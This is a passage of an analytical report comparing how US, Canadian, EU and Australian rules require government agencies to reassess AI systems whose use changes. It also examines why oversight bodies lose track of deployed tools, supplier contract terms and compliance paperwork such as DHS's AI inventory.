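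If the assistant is high-impact, the agency must follow the reassessment procedure in its own impact assessment. OMB requires updates "periodically" and as appropriate, but doesn't set an interval or specify how much of the work to repeat. It also encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with substantially similar risks. Sorting is related to summarising, but the risks differ, because a bad summary could previously do little harm if the caseworker read the file promptly. An official in a hurry might still describe the two uses as closely related.

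After a written risk assessment, a chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, recertify it every year, and reassess it if the conditions or context of use change significantly. For example, if the officer had waived part of the human oversight requirement because caseworkers read every file promptly, a slow queue for their review would remove the reason for the waiver. A summary table at the end of OMB's memorandum also sets a deadline for reporting classifications and waivers to OMB 30 days after "significant modifications", but the main text doesn't explain it.

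The office might also say that its assistant is exempt from the minimum practices because it is still in a pilot. OMB doesn't limit how many users a pilot can have or how many months it can last. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. But the chief AI officer certifies a proposed use, and it would be hard to argue that a certificate for helping caseworkers read files also covers deciding whose claim they read first.

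In Canada, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for the update, unless the head of the department has named someone else. The department must update any assessment answers that have changed and publish the results. A higher score could move the system to a level where a human must make the final decision. The 2023 text requires outside expert review and formal approval before production but doesn't mention repeating them after a change, so it is less clear whether the department must do so.

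If a Canadian department's system contains proprietary software, the department must ensure that the supplier delivers every released version, and the government must keep the right to test those versions for audits and investigations. This unusual right could let an auditor run last year's assistant beside this year's to compare them. This comparison is much harder to arrange for a large language model that the supplier runs on its own computers.

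The EU divides the duties between suppliers and deployers, and a benefits office that uses a supplier's product is a *deployer*. If the system is high-risk, a public deployer must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must describe, including the process in which the office will use the system, the groups it may affect, the specific risks, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. The office must update this information if it "considers" that any of it has changed. Sorting changes the process and probably the risks, so an honest office would have to update the assessment. But the duty depends on the office's own judgment, so an office that hasn't noticed the new queues won't know to make the update.

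The Omnibus allows offices to include or refer to relevant parts of their data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but an office that updates one document will have to check that the other is still consistent with it.

Deployers of high-risk AI must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they must also tell people when high-risk AI helps make decisions about them. If the supplier's instructions rule out sorting, the office would be breaking the rules by doing it, even if it didn't need a new assessment.

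A deployer can also become a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A government office that did this would need to carry out a conformity assessment of a product it didn't build. Under the amended Article 25, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces, the original supplier must provide documents, information about known limitations and access for testing. But the supplier owes no such help if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and suppliers of general-purpose assistants have an obvious reason to include that statement in their terms.

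For each use in scope, Australia's policy requires the agency to name an accountable owner, enter the use in an internal register and assess its impact. If the benefits office had treated the assistant as a minor reading aid outside the policy, the sorting might bring it into scope. The agency decides whether a two-month delay counts as a material influence on an administrative decision.

### If nobody acts

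The US policy has the most drastic remedy because it requires agencies to stop using non-compliant high-impact AI. OMB can request evidence of compliance during periodic reviews or at other times. But OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant in the slow queue can't use it to demand a reassessment. And if the agency has never classified the assistant as high-impact, the minimum practices don't apply to it.

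In Canada, the Treasury Board can impose any measure it considers appropriate, as long as the Financial Administration Act allows it. The government's compliance framework sets out consequences for institutions and individual officials. The directive doesn't automatically suspend a system whose assessment is out of date.

The EU has outside regulators and fines. Member states must set penalties for breaches of the Act, and the Omnibus made it possible to fine a supplier for failing to cooperate with a new provider. But each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so a benefits office could face a large fine in one country and none in another for the same failure.

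Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the slow queue filled with disabled claimants because the assistant handled their medical letters badly, that might count as unlawful discrimination and therefore as a serious incident. An ordinary late payment probably would not. Any report would come after the harm, and only if somebody had connected the delays with the summaries.

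Australia's policy is an instruction to government agencies and sets no fine. An agency that ignored it would answer mainly to its own leadership and the Digital Transformation Agency, and perhaps to Parliament or the auditor-general.

### The four sets of rules compared

The EU column describes the high-risk rules that start in December 2027, apart from the last row, which also gives the position today.

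| | United States | Canada | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a duty?** | A significant modification, including a change of context or purpose; periodic updates | Any change of functionality or scope; scheduled reviews | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose; for the rights assessment, outdated information | A use that meets the policy's criteria, such as material influence on administrative decisions |
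| **Who decides?** | The agency; its chief AI officer can reopen classifications | The assistant deputy minister in charge, or a named substitute | The provider for the product; the deployer for its rights assessment | The agency |
| **What must follow?** | Reassessment under the agency's own procedure | An updated and published assessment | A new conformity assessment, an updated rights assessment, or both | An impact assessment, an accountable owner and a register entry |
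| **What if nothing is done?** | The agency must stop using non-compliant high-impact AI | Measures chosen by the Treasury Board | Penalties under national law; fines on public bodies vary by country | No fine |
| **Is a new assessment required when staff sort claims by summary?** | **Arguable** | **Clearly required** | **Not yet; arguable from December 2027** | **Arguable** |

Under the US rules, the answer depends on whether the agency already classifies the assistant as high-impact. If it does, the case for reassessment is strong, because the documents describe a different use. If it doesn't, the agency must decide whether the summaries are now a principal basis for an action that significantly affects access to benefits. Someone who can't pay her rent for two months would say that they are. The agency could reply that a caseworker will make the decision and that it will be the same in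 the end.

The answer under EU law is uncertain for similar reasons. CERRE discusses a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and others use it to compare candidates systematically. Building a tool to rank CVs would clearly make the company a provider of high-risk AI, but CERRE finds it much less clear whether these informal uses would. Sorting claims by summary falls between building a tool and using an assistant informally, because the office hasn't built a ranking tool but has made its assistant's output part of a routine that treats some claimants worse than others.

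The Act also exempts some uses on the sensitive list that pose no significant risk, such as tools that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, which might include writing a summary. The provider must record its reasons before it releases the product, and national authorities can ask to see them. The Commission published draft guidelines on the exemption in 2026 and invited comments until 23 July. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. If the final guidelines keep it that narrow, offices will find it harder to describe sorting as only preparatory.

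### Vague triggers and precise ones

Critics can fairly object that words such as "significant", "substantial" and "meaningfully" leave too much to interpretation. Two conscientious managers could reach opposite conclusions from the same queues. A manager under pressure can choose the conclusion that requires less work without lying, and an auditor will struggle to show a year later that it was wrong. Vague wording can also lead to too much work. CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of general-purpose assistants into providers of high-risk systems. Its corporate members would benefit from a higher threshold, but the concern is reasonable. A school would gain little from having to complete a conformity assessment just because its teachers drafted exercises with a chatbot.

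The usual objection to a precise threshold is that people will keep their changes just below it. Suppose the rule requires a new assessment whenever the number of cases grows by more than 20% at once. An office could expand by 19% four times and double its caseload without triggering the rule. Comparing each expansion with the caseload at the last full assessment would solve this problem, because the second expansion would bring total growth to 42%. But the office could still avoid a new assessment by buying a second assistant and counting its cases separately.

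Precise thresholds also cover only the changes that the people who set them anticipated. The benefits office could have had limits on caseload, error rate and model version, and the new sorting practice would have stayed within all of them. Somebody who asked OMB's question about whether the old documents now mislead people would catch it. But a numerical limit is much better at catching gradual growth, because no single week's increase looks significant to staff.

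Rule-makers can list events that always require reassessment, such as a new model, a new team of users or a new effect on claimants, and apply a broad test of significance to all other changes. The EU does something similar with its exemption for planned changes, which lets a provider specify and assess future changes at the start. But the provider also chooses how broad the plan is, which CERRE calls a strategic choice because a broad plan reduces the number of later reassessments. An assessor would need to reject a plan that covered "improvements to performance" and insist on one that named each change and the tests for it.

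These rules also rely on the people closest to a change to report it, a weakness that clearer wording would do less to fix. The caseworkers who know about the two queues may never have seen the impact assessment, and the official who signed it and knows what it permits may never have heard of the queues. Canada's trigger, as worded, is the clearest for this case, but it works only if one of them tells the other.

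## Why do governing bodies lose sight of systems in use?

A governing body learns most of what it knows about a system from the people who run it, and information can go missing even when nobody hides it. The caseworkers who set up the fast and slow queues may not realise that a change in their routine matters to anyone else. If a supplier runs the software, the caseworkers may not even know that it has changed.

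### Governance waits for an event

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, found that six German agencies generally didn't treat governance as a continuing process once a system was approved or in use. In February and March 2025 they interviewed six officials, one from each agency (three federal, two state and one municipal), for about half an hour each. The officials said specialist units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility joined a project when the project team approached them. Teams did so when they started a new project, used a new kind of data, added a feature or moved from a proof of concept to an internal prototype.

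This arrangement can work well when a team recognises that something has changed. If the benefits office wants its assistant to read bank statements, the team knows this is new data and calls the data protection officer. But sorting claims by their summaries involves no new data, feature or stage of deployment, so nothing prompts the team to call. Gradual changes are even easier to miss. If caseworkers read a little less of each file every month, no single change seems big enough to report.

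Agents will make consultation harder because they act so often. An agent that takes ten steps on each of 60,000 files a year performs 600,000 actions. Schmitz and colleagues argue that communication between operating teams and governance units is already too burdensome, so some responsibility must move to the departments that use the agents.

Project teams and compliance units often had an adversarial relationship. Projects frequently went through several rounds of redesign before approval, and some interviewees reported "self-censorship", including cutting a project's scope before involving the compliance units. The unit then never hears what the team wanted to do, so it can't suggest a safer way to do it. The smaller project may still be safer, and a unit with a veto should discourage reckless ideas. But a team that dropped a feature to get approval also has a reason to add it quietly later,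 though the interviews don't show how often that happens.

Six interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. The interviewees volunteered from a certificate course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. Most people on the course didn't volunteer, often because of information security and privacy. To protect the interviewees, the researchers published only combined findings, so readers can't tell how many of the six described each problem.

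The interviews also took place before most of the EU's AI Act applied. Only one official mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority, and more such bodies may exist by now. But the central finding is plausible outside Germany too, since the American and Canadian rules also rely heavily on the operating team to recognise a change.

### The case for separate compliance units

Agencies have good reasons to keep compliance staff out of the operating teams, even though staff inside those teams would see the two queues for themselves. A team under pressure to clear a backlog wants the fast queue to work, so it is a poor judge of whether the slow queue is fair. An officer who isn't responsible for the backlog can refuse a project more easily. In the German agencies, compliance units could veto projects. EU law requires public bodies to have a data protection officer and forbids them to instruct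 the officer on how to do the job.

Scarce legal expertise is another reason for a central unit. An agency may employ only one lawyer who knows how data protection law applies to medical letters. If she joined the eligibility team, the other teams would lose her help. In a central unit, she can also notice that three departments have bought the same AI assistant and that one of them has had trouble with it.

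Some of the German interviewees had worked in mixed arrangements, such as steering teams that included governance staff, or informal networks of AI specialists from across the agency. They reported more successful projects and smoother governance, but this is their own judgement, and governance can also feel smooth because nobody objects. Schmitz and colleagues recommend giving operating departments more responsibility under central coordination. They would keep some central oversight because the technology may influence the judgement of staff who both use and oversee it.

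An agency could also leave the veto with a separate unit and let that unit see more of how the system is used. If the data protection officer could read the assistant's usage logs, she might notice that staff had started summarising every claim within minutes of its arrival, and ask why. She would need the time to read the logs and enough technical knowledge to understand them. The German officials said that digital skills were generally scarce outside the digital units and that workloads were often very high.

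### What inventories miss

An agency compiles its inventory by asking its own offices, so a use that nobody reports leaves no gap for a reader to notice.

Agencies' AI inventories have also included systems that aren't AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the US Department of Homeland Security's inventory, which listed two cybersecurity uses. Officials told the auditors that one of them wasn't AI. The department's review process didn't check whether entries described AI.

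The department has since corrected this. Under guidance from October 2024, an inventory manager in each part of the department consults technical and operational staff about each use, and a department-wide lead reviews the submissions. GAO has closed its recommendation as implemented. The new checks should catch most wrong entries but will probably be worse at finding missing ones, because reviewers start from what each office submits.

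GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases to review how federal agencies buy AI. While GAO was choosing them, agency leaders suggested a recent use of AI that was not in the public inventory. This is only one case, and the agency may not have updated its list yet. For the Defense Department, which doesn't have to publish an inventory, GAO worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities.

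Annual reporting adds a delay. OMB published the combined list for 2025 in April 2026, so a use that began a week later may not appear in a combined list until spring 2027, unless the agency updates its own inventory sooner. In the meantime, the benefits office could start sorting claims by summary, cause months of late payments and then stop. And if an agency reclassifies a use as no longer high-impact, it has to report less about the use's risks on the inventory form.

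### Software outside the definition

Officials who oversee AI see only the software that their rules count as AI. In the United States, those rules exclude the software that an agency uses to calculate benefits. If programmers misread a new regulation on earnings, that software may underpay thousands of people. The agency's chief AI officer has no formal reason to hear about the error, although the IT department or the financial auditors may hear about it.

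A combination of AI and fixed rules can be harder to oversee than either one alone. Suppose an AI assistant records which documents are in each claim file, and an ordinary program suspends any claim without a payslip. The assistant might be accurately listed in an AI inventory as "identifies document types", while the program that suspends claims is left out. An overseer would need to follow a claim from arrival to payment to see that a misread payslip can stop someone's money.

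Familiar office software can also fall outside the rules. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 exempts common commercial products that contain AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, included this exemption in its June 2026 draft of a standard contract clause for AI. The draft gave word processors and map navigation systems as examples.

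The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, pointed out that the act predates the widespread availability of generative AI and concluded that the exception should be broader. It gave the example of a work management platform whose AI features a customer can switch off without affecting the main purpose of the contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of companies that sell to the federal government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft didn't define "common", so its members couldn't tell whether business software with a built-in AI assistant would qualify.

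The companies are partly right, because no agency can assess every program that corrects spelling. But an exception for a product also covers whatever people do with it. An update might add a "summarise" button to the benefits office's word processor, and caseworkers could use it to condense medical reports. The office would then have a second case-file assistant without having bought one, so there would be no proposal, risk classification or impact assessment for it.

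GSA itself had a similar experience with software it bought to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment. The supplier also offered a customer-service chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. GAO notes that agencies can get new capabilities faster this way, but if they don't add contract terms for the AI, they may face unexpected costs or a model that becomes less reliable over time.

GSA didn't take the trade associations' advice. Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. The language model must be a material feature of the product, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause also doesn't apply if the government neither requires nor uses the AI features and puts none of its data through them. This test suits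 the word processor better because it depends partly on whether and how the office uses the AI button. But the clause covers only products built on large language models, so it would still exclude a statistical fraud model.

### Tools nobody approved

A caseworker might paste a long medical letter into a free chatbot, read the three-sentence summary and type her conclusion into the case notes. The data protection officer wouldn't know that medical information had left the office, nor would the caseworker's supervisor know that software had influenced the notes. If the claimant appealed, the tribunal would see notes that looked like the caseworker's own reading of the letter, and nobody would think to compare the summary with the original.

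An agency may have no unit responsible for shadow AI, the AI tools that employees use without approval. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, argue that an employee's use of a chatbot falls outside the formal mandates of the IT, cybersecurity, legal and procurement departments. For example, the procurement department has no purchase to review. They also compared five widely used frameworks for managing security, IT and AI risks, and judged that none covered shadow AI in enough detail for public bodies.

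The paper is a conceptual analysis of earlier work and contains no new data. In one of its examples, Britain's Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 about putting sensitive data into generative AI tools. By then, many civil servants were already using such tools to draft policy and letters.

It is hard to say how common shadow AI is in government. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard, in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with an AI platform. But the survey wasn't about public bodies, and a security company benefits from alarming results. The European interviews by Mikalef and colleagues are better evidence about officials, but they don't show how common shadow AI is.

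An agency can search its network records for visits to AI websites, and Ontario's auditor general has reported on such visits by government staff. But network records don't show how staff use AI on their own phones, or whether they asked for a recipe or for an opinion on a claimant's honesty. Staff surveys can cover both phone use and what staff use AI for, if staff believe they won't be punished for honest answers.

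If an agency bans AI assistants, staff may use them on personal phones, where the agency can see even less. Providing an approved assistant removes one reason to go elsewhere, and the agency can require the supplier to keep logs. But approving a tool doesn't show the agency what staff use it for. If a caseworker starts asking the approved chatbot which claimants seem credible, that use won't automatically appear in the agency's inventory, and somebody would have to read the logs or ask her to find out.

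### What suppliers know and agencies don't

An agency may buy an assistant from one company, which built it on a second company's model, which runs on a third company's computers. Information about a change has to pass through all of them before it reaches the caseworker.

The agency usually can't inspect the training data, so the benefits office can't check whether the model was trained on many handwritten letters or on much text in the languages its claimants speak. Developers protect this information as a trade secret, and it would be of limited use to the office anyway. The office would learn more about how the model handles its claimants' files by testing it on 500 of them than by reading a description of billions of web pages.

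Missing information about model changes is a more practical problem. If the summaries suddenly become shorter, the team can't tell what the supplier changed, so it doesn't know which earlier tests still apply.

The supplier may also hold the only logs. Suppose an AI agent wrongly suspends a claim, and the claimant phones to ask why. To answer her, a caseworker needs to know which documents the agent opened and what it did next. Without the log, he can see that the claim is suspended but can't trace the mistake, and the same fault may be stopping other people's payments.

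Suppliers may not pass on test results or problems reported by other customers. For example, a supplier may know from one customer's complaint that its assistant often misreads scanned tables, while a benefits office using the same assistant learns this from its own claimants' appeals.

GAO found several cases where a contract limited what officials could check or demand. It reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. GAO chose them for variety, so they can't show how common each problem is across the government.

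The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI system to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. Officials used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, but this restricted the AI terms they could add. As a result, they couldn't require the supplier to test the system after the award to improve its planning features.

Maven, a military programme, uses AI to find potential targets in images for people to assess. Its early contracts lacked clear requirements because the Defense Department wanted the technology quickly. Officials found they couldn't hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliverables, and have been adding performance requirements to later contracts. At Veterans Affairs, officials working on a system for benefits claims said the department's standard contract language for AI was out of date and didn't protect veterans'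 information well enough.

Agencies also lose information they already have. FEMA staff found that a model for assessing storm and flood damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They told the supplier but didn't write the problem down for their colleagues. FEMA then kept the supplier for another 12 months, and staff elsewhere in the country could have used the model without knowing about the weakness. Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, says it has since retired both FEMA systems. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to collect such lessons systematically.

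### Contract terms that help

GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its purchasing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. Officials can add it to existing contracts but don't have to, so older systems may continue without it.

The clause overrides a supplier's terms of service where they conflict, and the supplier must report a material violation within 72 hours. The table lists the terms most relevant to oversight. It is based on Will's report and on *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology blogger's analysis of the clause.

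| What the agency needs to know | What the supplier must do | Where this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Has a change made the system worse? | Give notice within seven days of identifying a material change that increases bias, harms performance or weakens safeguards | The seven days start only when the supplier identifies the change |
| Will a new model work? | Make reasonable efforts to offer it alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | Reasonable efforts may not produce access |
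| Is another company retiring the model? | Pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor | The other company chooses the date |
| What did the system do? | Provide a summary of recorded actions, sources and choices of model | The summary covers only what the system records |
| How does it perform now? | Make best efforts to provide tools for the government's own automated tests | The agency needs test cases and people to run them |

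The seven-day rule still allows long delays, because the seven days start when the supplier identifies a change, which can be weeks after it happened. Suppose a supplier changes the assistant on 1 March, notices on 20 April that it now omits more doctors' letters, and tells the office on 27 April. The supplier has met the deadline, but an office that handles 60,000 files a year has by then processed about 9,400 of them with the worse version. A supplier that rarely tests its product may never identify the change, so it would never have to report it. GSA's first draft was stricter and required advance notice of material changes, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*.

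The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any negative effects found. With that information, the benefits office would know where to look first. But the duty covers only changes for the worse, and the supplier may consider a change an improvement when the office would consider it a fault. For example, a model that writes better summaries on average could still be worse at reading handwritten letters.

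The right to test is probably the most valuable term because it doesn't depend on the supplier noticing anything. The government can test the system as its own staff use it, with its own settings. This matters because a model can behave differently once a supplier has added instructions and connected it to other software. Agencies should not share their test files with the supplier, who could otherwise tune the product to pass. OMB's purchasing policy includes similar advice. Testing creates work for the agency, which has to choose the files, write down what a correct summary of each one contains, and replace them when the law changes. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had trouble getting access to technical experts.

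The government can also suspend a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier satisfactorily addressed the performance problems. An office can use this power only if it has another way to process its claims. If it has cut the staff who used to read the files, suspending the assistant may delay everyone's payments.

Retirement notices give an agency a date to plan around. Zava gives the example of a Claude model that Anthropic retired on 30 November 2026 after announcing the date on 30 September. An agency that bought this model through another company might have heard on 7 October, leaving it 54 days to test the replacement and update its documents. OpenAI scheduled its dashboard for evaluating models to close on 30 November too, so a customer that relied on it would have had to rebuild its tests at the same time.

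A contract can also name a dated version of the model and forbid the supplier to replace it until the agency has tested the next one. The agency then knows which model produced a given summary and can repeat an old test on that model. To be effective, the term should also cover the filters, the settings and the supplier's own instructions to the model. The drawbacks are that the agency waits longer for improvements and that the developer will eventually retire the old version.

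In the clause requiring the log, GSA acknowledges that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary can show that an agent never opened the payslip, but not why the agent treated a payslip it did open as irrelevant. If the system can't produce such a summary when the agency signs the contract, the supplier may develop the feature later and offer an interim solution.

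### The suppliers' objections

Companies that resell or build on other companies' models say they can't provide some of this information. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA in August 2026 that most contractors don't own or run the underlying model. The June draft required contractors to provide logs, monitor bias and certify facts about the model's configuration, but all of this depended on developers whose standard terms might not allow it. The coalition asked GSA not to hold a contractor liable when a developer refused to cooperate. The Business Software Alliance similarly complained that contractors have no way to pass government requirements up to a developer.

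Other objections concern the burden of compliance. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* warned that, under the first draft, small businesses might struggle to keep up with change notices when the platform they use updates frequently. Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA softened several duties in the final version of the clause. It requires "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts" where contractors might be unable to keep a firm promise, and they need only pass on another company's retirement notice. Will (2026) reported a mixed response in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling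 to the government. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the clause a significant improvement on the earlier drafts.

Some of the criticism was about how the government might use its right to test models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could use the last phrase, which is vague, to reject suppliers whose products they dislike for political reasons. A benefits office can use the right to test to find missing doctors' letters, but an administration could also use it to pressure a company over its model's answers.

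As the resellers say, a small company can't force a large developer to hand over its logs, and making the small company liable wouldn't by itself get the logs to the caseworker. But some contractors can negotiate better terms. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) advised contractors to get a contractual right to advance notice when their own providers change a model, and they have a stronger reason to ask when many government contracts contain the same clause. If a developer still refuses, the agency at least learns this before it buys. It could accept the product for drafting newsletters but choose another for claimants' files, such as a downloadable model that it runs and logs on its own servers.

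## How does oversight turn into paperwork?

An office can have good information about its system and do nothing except file it. Suppose the benefits office uses its right to test the case-file assistant. Every month an analyst runs 200 old files through it, compares the summaries with the documents and saves the results in a shared folder. Over a year the error rate rises from 3% to 8%, but nobody else reads the results. The manager could still truthfully tell OMB that the office monitors the assistant.

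Nobody in the office has lied or broken a rule. Sociologists have tried to explain this kind of behaviour since the 1970s, and we can use the April 2026 US deadline for AI safeguards to test their explanations.

### Why the forms and the work come apart

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why schools, hospitals and government agencies have such elaborate formal structures when researchers kept finding that daily work didn't follow them. They argued that these bodies survive on outsiders' confidence more than on measured results. An education is much harder to inspect than a car, so a school gets its money for having certified teachers and an approved curriculum, even if its pupils learn little.

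General rules often fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources can conflict. Managers who inspected the work closely would create a public record of these failures. So the organisation keeps its formal structure separate from its daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. Managers inspect less, or turn inspection into a ceremony, and data about results disappear. Staff sort out practical problems informally, and everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job. These assumptions can be sincere. In the benefits office, the data protection officer may believe that caseworkers read every file, while the caseworkers believe that somebody has tested the assistant.

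If Meyer and Rowan are right, agencies' AI assessments will look alike on paper and have little effect on how staff use the tools. Their theory also predicts more serious inspection where outsiders can easily judge the results, so a benefits calculator should be inspected more closely than a case-file assistant. Assessments that regularly lead agencies to change or stop their tools would count against the theory.

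Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't redo all the work of a large organisation, so they check its system for controlling the work. At the benefits office, they would ask for the monitoring plan and the minutes of meetings, and probably wouldn't compare 500 summaries with the files. This is often sensible, because a good control catches errors all year. But organisations learn what auditors look at and produce more of it. Staff may keep the audit documents separate from their real work, or the documents may displace that work, so that caseworkers spend their time recording that they have read files instead of reading them. Power's account implies that reviewers of government AI will mostly report on whether records are complete. If auditors regularly redid a sample of the work, that would be evidence against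 his account.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how organisations respond to vague laws. According to a summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, US civil rights law banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what compliance meant and how to measure it. Many set up equal opportunity offices and wrote policies, which were visible signs of compliance whether or not hiring changed. Edelman later argued that courts came to accept these offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment. Applied to AI, her theory suggests that agencies will settle on a lenient reading of a phrase such as "principal basis", and that their overseers will come to accept it. Agencies choosing stricter readings than they had to, or overseers rejecting lenient ones, would be evidence against her theory.

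Evidence from other fields is mixed. In areas from environmental to health care law, US firms can reduce their liability by showing they have "effective" internal compliance structures. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec found little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct. But *Resisting or Governing Risk*, a paper on how professionals respond to safety rules, also cites studies in which regulation did change how professionals worked.

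### The April 2026 deadline

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply OMB's minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table combines the agencies' answers with their updated inventories.

| Agency | What it did or reported | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
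| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | No gap reported |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short; listed one high-impact use, which removes personal information | No gap reported |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring protocols and independent review unfinished |
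| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | No appeal process listed for its other two high-impact uses |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact | No comment to FedScoop |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact | One deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
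| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to stop any use | Inventory gives no risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update in time for the article | Everything |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that oversight is more than paperwork. Its high-impact uses include AI that helps staff review colonoscopies and breast exams, so the safeguards matter to patients. If staff stopped using the four withdrawn tools, the deadline changed how they worked as well as what they reported. But the 90 completed entries show only that someone filled in the fields.

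NASA's spokesperson said the guardrails were in place, but the agency's own inventory listed two of them as unfinished, which at least made the contradiction visible. The contradiction is consistent with decoupling, although the spokesperson may just have had outdated information.

The reclassifications at Energy and the EPA are harder to judge. Most people use a general office assistant to draft emails or find documents, so Oak Ridge may have been too cautious when it first labelled its Copilot tools high-impact. A deadline gives officials a good reason to recheck a doubtful label, but also a reason to drop a correct one that is about to create a lot of work. Either motive would lead to the same change in the same month, and only a written reason for the change would help a reader tell which was behind it.

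The Department of Energy had also waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it classed the tool as not high-impact. The minimum practices don't apply to such a tool, so it needed no waiver. Perhaps the laboratory was being careful, or staff may have filled in the fields without thinking about what the classification meant.

### Homeland Security's inventory

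The Department of Homeland Security had more hard cases than most agencies. In January 2026 it listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and 108 as not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Another 46 were on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, but the department had decided they didn't meet the definition.

One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, had been using it since May 2025. By January, ICE had not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring protocols, and had no appeal process for people the app affected.

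The following month, GAO found that the inventory contained the required information (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). GAO could be right even though Mobile Fortify lacked safeguards, because "in progress" is a valid entry. This fits Power's theory well, since the auditors examined the record of the controls, not the app itself. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, however, argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the disclosures by the department and ICE fell short of even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

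In July, more than three months after the deadline, the department published a revised inventory. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" without giving a reason, and had erased its earlier safeguard entries. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought this might be the most troubling entry because the agency "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it".

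ICE moved a tool for capturing and analysing licence plates back to pilot status, again without giving a reason, and deleted its safeguard entries too. Those entries had all read "in progress", so readers lost little detail. But ICE had been operating the tool since September 2025. OMB exempts only pilots that are limited in scale and duration, so a return to a pilot should mean fewer cameras, fewer officers or an end date. The inventory doesn't show whether ICE made any of these changes.

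The department also corrected some entries in ways that made it look worse. It had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but the July version gave a start date of June 2025. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards. It marked the appeal process "not applicable". Bowman disputed this because a mistake could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

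### The case for the forms

Some of these changes look like oversight working as intended. For example, the department explained why it downgraded a visa database, which officers use to search applicants' records, with facial recognition to detect fraud. It said the database's outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. A critic might reply that a face match could easily decide a fraud case, but the department at least gave a reason that can be disputed, which it did not do for the travellers' identity tool.

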